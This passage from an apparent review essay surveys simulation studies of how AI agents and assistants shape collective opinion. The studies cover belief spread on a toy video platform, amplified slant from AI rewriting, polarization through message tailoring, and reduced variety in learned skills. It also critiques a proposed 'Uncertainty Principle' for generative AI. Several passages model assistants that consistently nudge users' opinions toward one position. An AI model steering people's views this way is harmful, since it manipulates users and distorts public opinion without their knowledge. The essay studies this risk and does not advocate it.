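Because field evidence is scarce, some researchers simulate whole populations. Bossens, Feng and Ong (2024), in *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs*, built a miniature video platform with 10 AIs and 20 simulated humans, each holding one of ten numbered beliefs. Participants posted messages, adjusted their posting to attract views and picked up beliefs from what they saw. AIs that posted more often, adapted faster and had more influence over recommendations received 80% to 95% of the views.

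The AIs in this simulation changed people's beliefs mainly because their own beliefs were fixed, like those of the committed minorities in the naming game, and not because they won attention. With all those advantages but no fixed belief, the AIs left only 10% of the humans at belief 0, which is what an even spread over ten beliefs would produce. When Bossens and colleagues fixed the AIs at belief 0 and gave them no other advantage, 48% of the humans ended up there. Adding the other advantages raised this only to 49%.

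The share reached 85% when the humans took their beliefs from only a few fixed channels. With 300 participants instead of 30, beliefs were spread much more evenly, so the high figures depend on people learning from a small group. The researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee any match with real users.

*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) also found that the effect of AI agents depended on how strong the existing majority was. In its simulation, 80 AI agents opposed the majority view among 200 simulated people. Many of these people changed sides when the majority was weak, as on capitalism, but the agents mostly moved supporters to neutral positions when it was strong, as on feminism.

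A small slant can also grow as it circulates. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models what happens when AI rewrites people's messages with a slight lean. In the model, average opinion eventually shifted by up to 8.9 times the lean that a single rewrite added. To illustrate, suppose every rewrite adds one point. If people give 10% weight to their original opinion and 90% to other people's rewritten messages, the total shift *y* settles where *y* = 0.9(*y* + 1), which is at 9 points. If they weight the two equally, it settles at 1 point. The size of the amplification in practice therefore depends on how much weight people give their original opinions, and the persistence trials suggest that they give them quite a lot.

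*Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (Michaud and Jansson, 2026) examines whether AI would divide a population. Its mean-field model tracks the average opinions of two groups instead of each person's opinion. In the model, the groups can polarize if people filter what they hear through their existing views, if they mostly hear from their own group, or if AI tailors messages to the receiver. AI that only rewrites messages for their senders can't separate groups that mix completely, because both groups hear the same rewritten mixture.

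Suppose the groups start at 0.1 and −0.1 and mix completely, so the average message is 0. Tailoring replaces a fraction *τ* of each message with the receiver's own view, so the first group receives 0.1*τ*. The model then multiplies this by *β*, the force of the messages, and applies tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. Each group moves toward what it hears. With *β* = 2 and *τ* = 0.4, the first group hears about 0.08, which is milder than its own view, and the groups move closer together. With *τ* = 0.6, it hears about 0.12, and they move apart.

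The threshold for a split is *βτ* = 1. Just above it, the split is fragile, because nudging both groups in the same direction brings them into agreement. At *τ* = 0.7 the split is stable, with the groups at about 0.81 and −0.81, but a population that starts with a strong enough lean to one side still ends up agreeing.

Since *τ* can't exceed 1, tailoring alone polarizes people only if *β* is greater than 1, meaning that the message comes across as stronger than the view it reflects. An assistant that only repeated people's opinions back to them would not divide them. Michaud and Jansson used no empirical data, so they don't show whether real assistants polarize people this way. The experiment in which agreeable chatbots made decisions converge is a reason to doubt that tailoring usually polarizes.

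AI could also reduce the variety available for later generations to learn from. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) models people who try to copy the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass that person, and the next generation copies those few. In the model, AI reduces both the average shortfall and the spread of results. The reductions are small when people use AI as a complement, for suggestions, and large when they use it as a substitute, to do most of the work.

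In this model, the average learner ends up at −*α* + 0.58*β* relative to the person they copied, and the best of *N* learners ends up at −*α* + *β*(0.58 + ln *N*). The table uses *N* = 1,000 and invented starting values of *α* = 7 and *β* = 1. Complements reduce *α* by 20% and *β* by 5%, while substitutes halve both, as in one of the paper's comparisons.

| Use of AI | Average learner | Best learner |
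|---|---|---|
| None | −6.4 | +0.5 |
| Complement | −5.1 | +1.5 |
| Substitute | −3.2 | +0.2 |

Substitute users do best on average, so when everyone can learn from everyone, people copy whoever is doing well and the substitute approach takes over. Progress then slows because the best learner hardly improves on the last generation. Complement users can win in the long run if groups mostly keep to themselves. In one set of simulations, they won reliably only when people learned how to use AI from their own group more than 90% of the time.

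Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks strong empirical validation. It is also about skills, which can improve from one generation to the next because some results are plainly better than others, and opinions on a tax don't improve in that way. The loss of variety might still carry over to opinions, because an unusual opinion can't spread if nobody is left to express it.

### Does measuring a culture make it less predictable?

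Guilbeault and colleagues argue that better measurement may not lead to better forecasts. Models trained on a culture's text can describe its opinions in great detail and have made some successful predictions. One model trained before the Covid-19 pandemic predicted the arguments that Republicans and Democrats would make about vaccine mandates. But that model was not part of the debate. People now use the same technology to write messages, recommend content and persuade, so it also changes the opinions it describes.

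Guilbeault and colleagues give the example of a pollster who discovers a new cluster of voters and tells campaigns about it. The campaigns write messages for those voters, some of the messages work, and the pollster's accurate description of the electorate goes out of date. They "playfully" call this the Uncertainty Principle for generative AI, after Werner Heisenberg's principle in physics that the more precisely we know a particle's position, the less precisely we can know its momentum.

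Under Heisenberg's principle, the uncertainty in position multiplied by the uncertainty in momentum can never be smaller than a known constant. The cultural version has no such constant and no agreed unit for how precisely someone has measured a culture. Guilbeault and colleagues acknowledge that the cultural version isn't a fundamental fact about the physical world and that prediction remains possible "within bounded windows". They also describe it as the latest case of an older pattern, in which people learn to measure something and then use the measurements to control it.

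The mechanism exists even without the physics, but it doesn't always make forecasting harder. A pollster who knew the campaigns' plans could include them in the forecast. A company whose assistant consistently pulled opinion toward one position might predict the public's views better than anyone could before, as in the model of a shared assistant, where average opinion follows a smooth curve. Outsiders who didn't know about the slant would make worse forecasts over the same period. On this view, AI could widen the gap between forecasters who know what the systems are doing and those who don't, without making culture itself less predictable.

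Guilbeault and colleagues state that forecasts are already getting worse. One work they cite for this is about model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose accuracy, but that doesn't show that predictions of public opinion have got worse. A direct test would apply one forecasting method, with the same amount of past data, to many opinions before and after AI assistants came into wide use. If the argument is right, the method's errors should have grown most on the subjects that people discuss most with AI.
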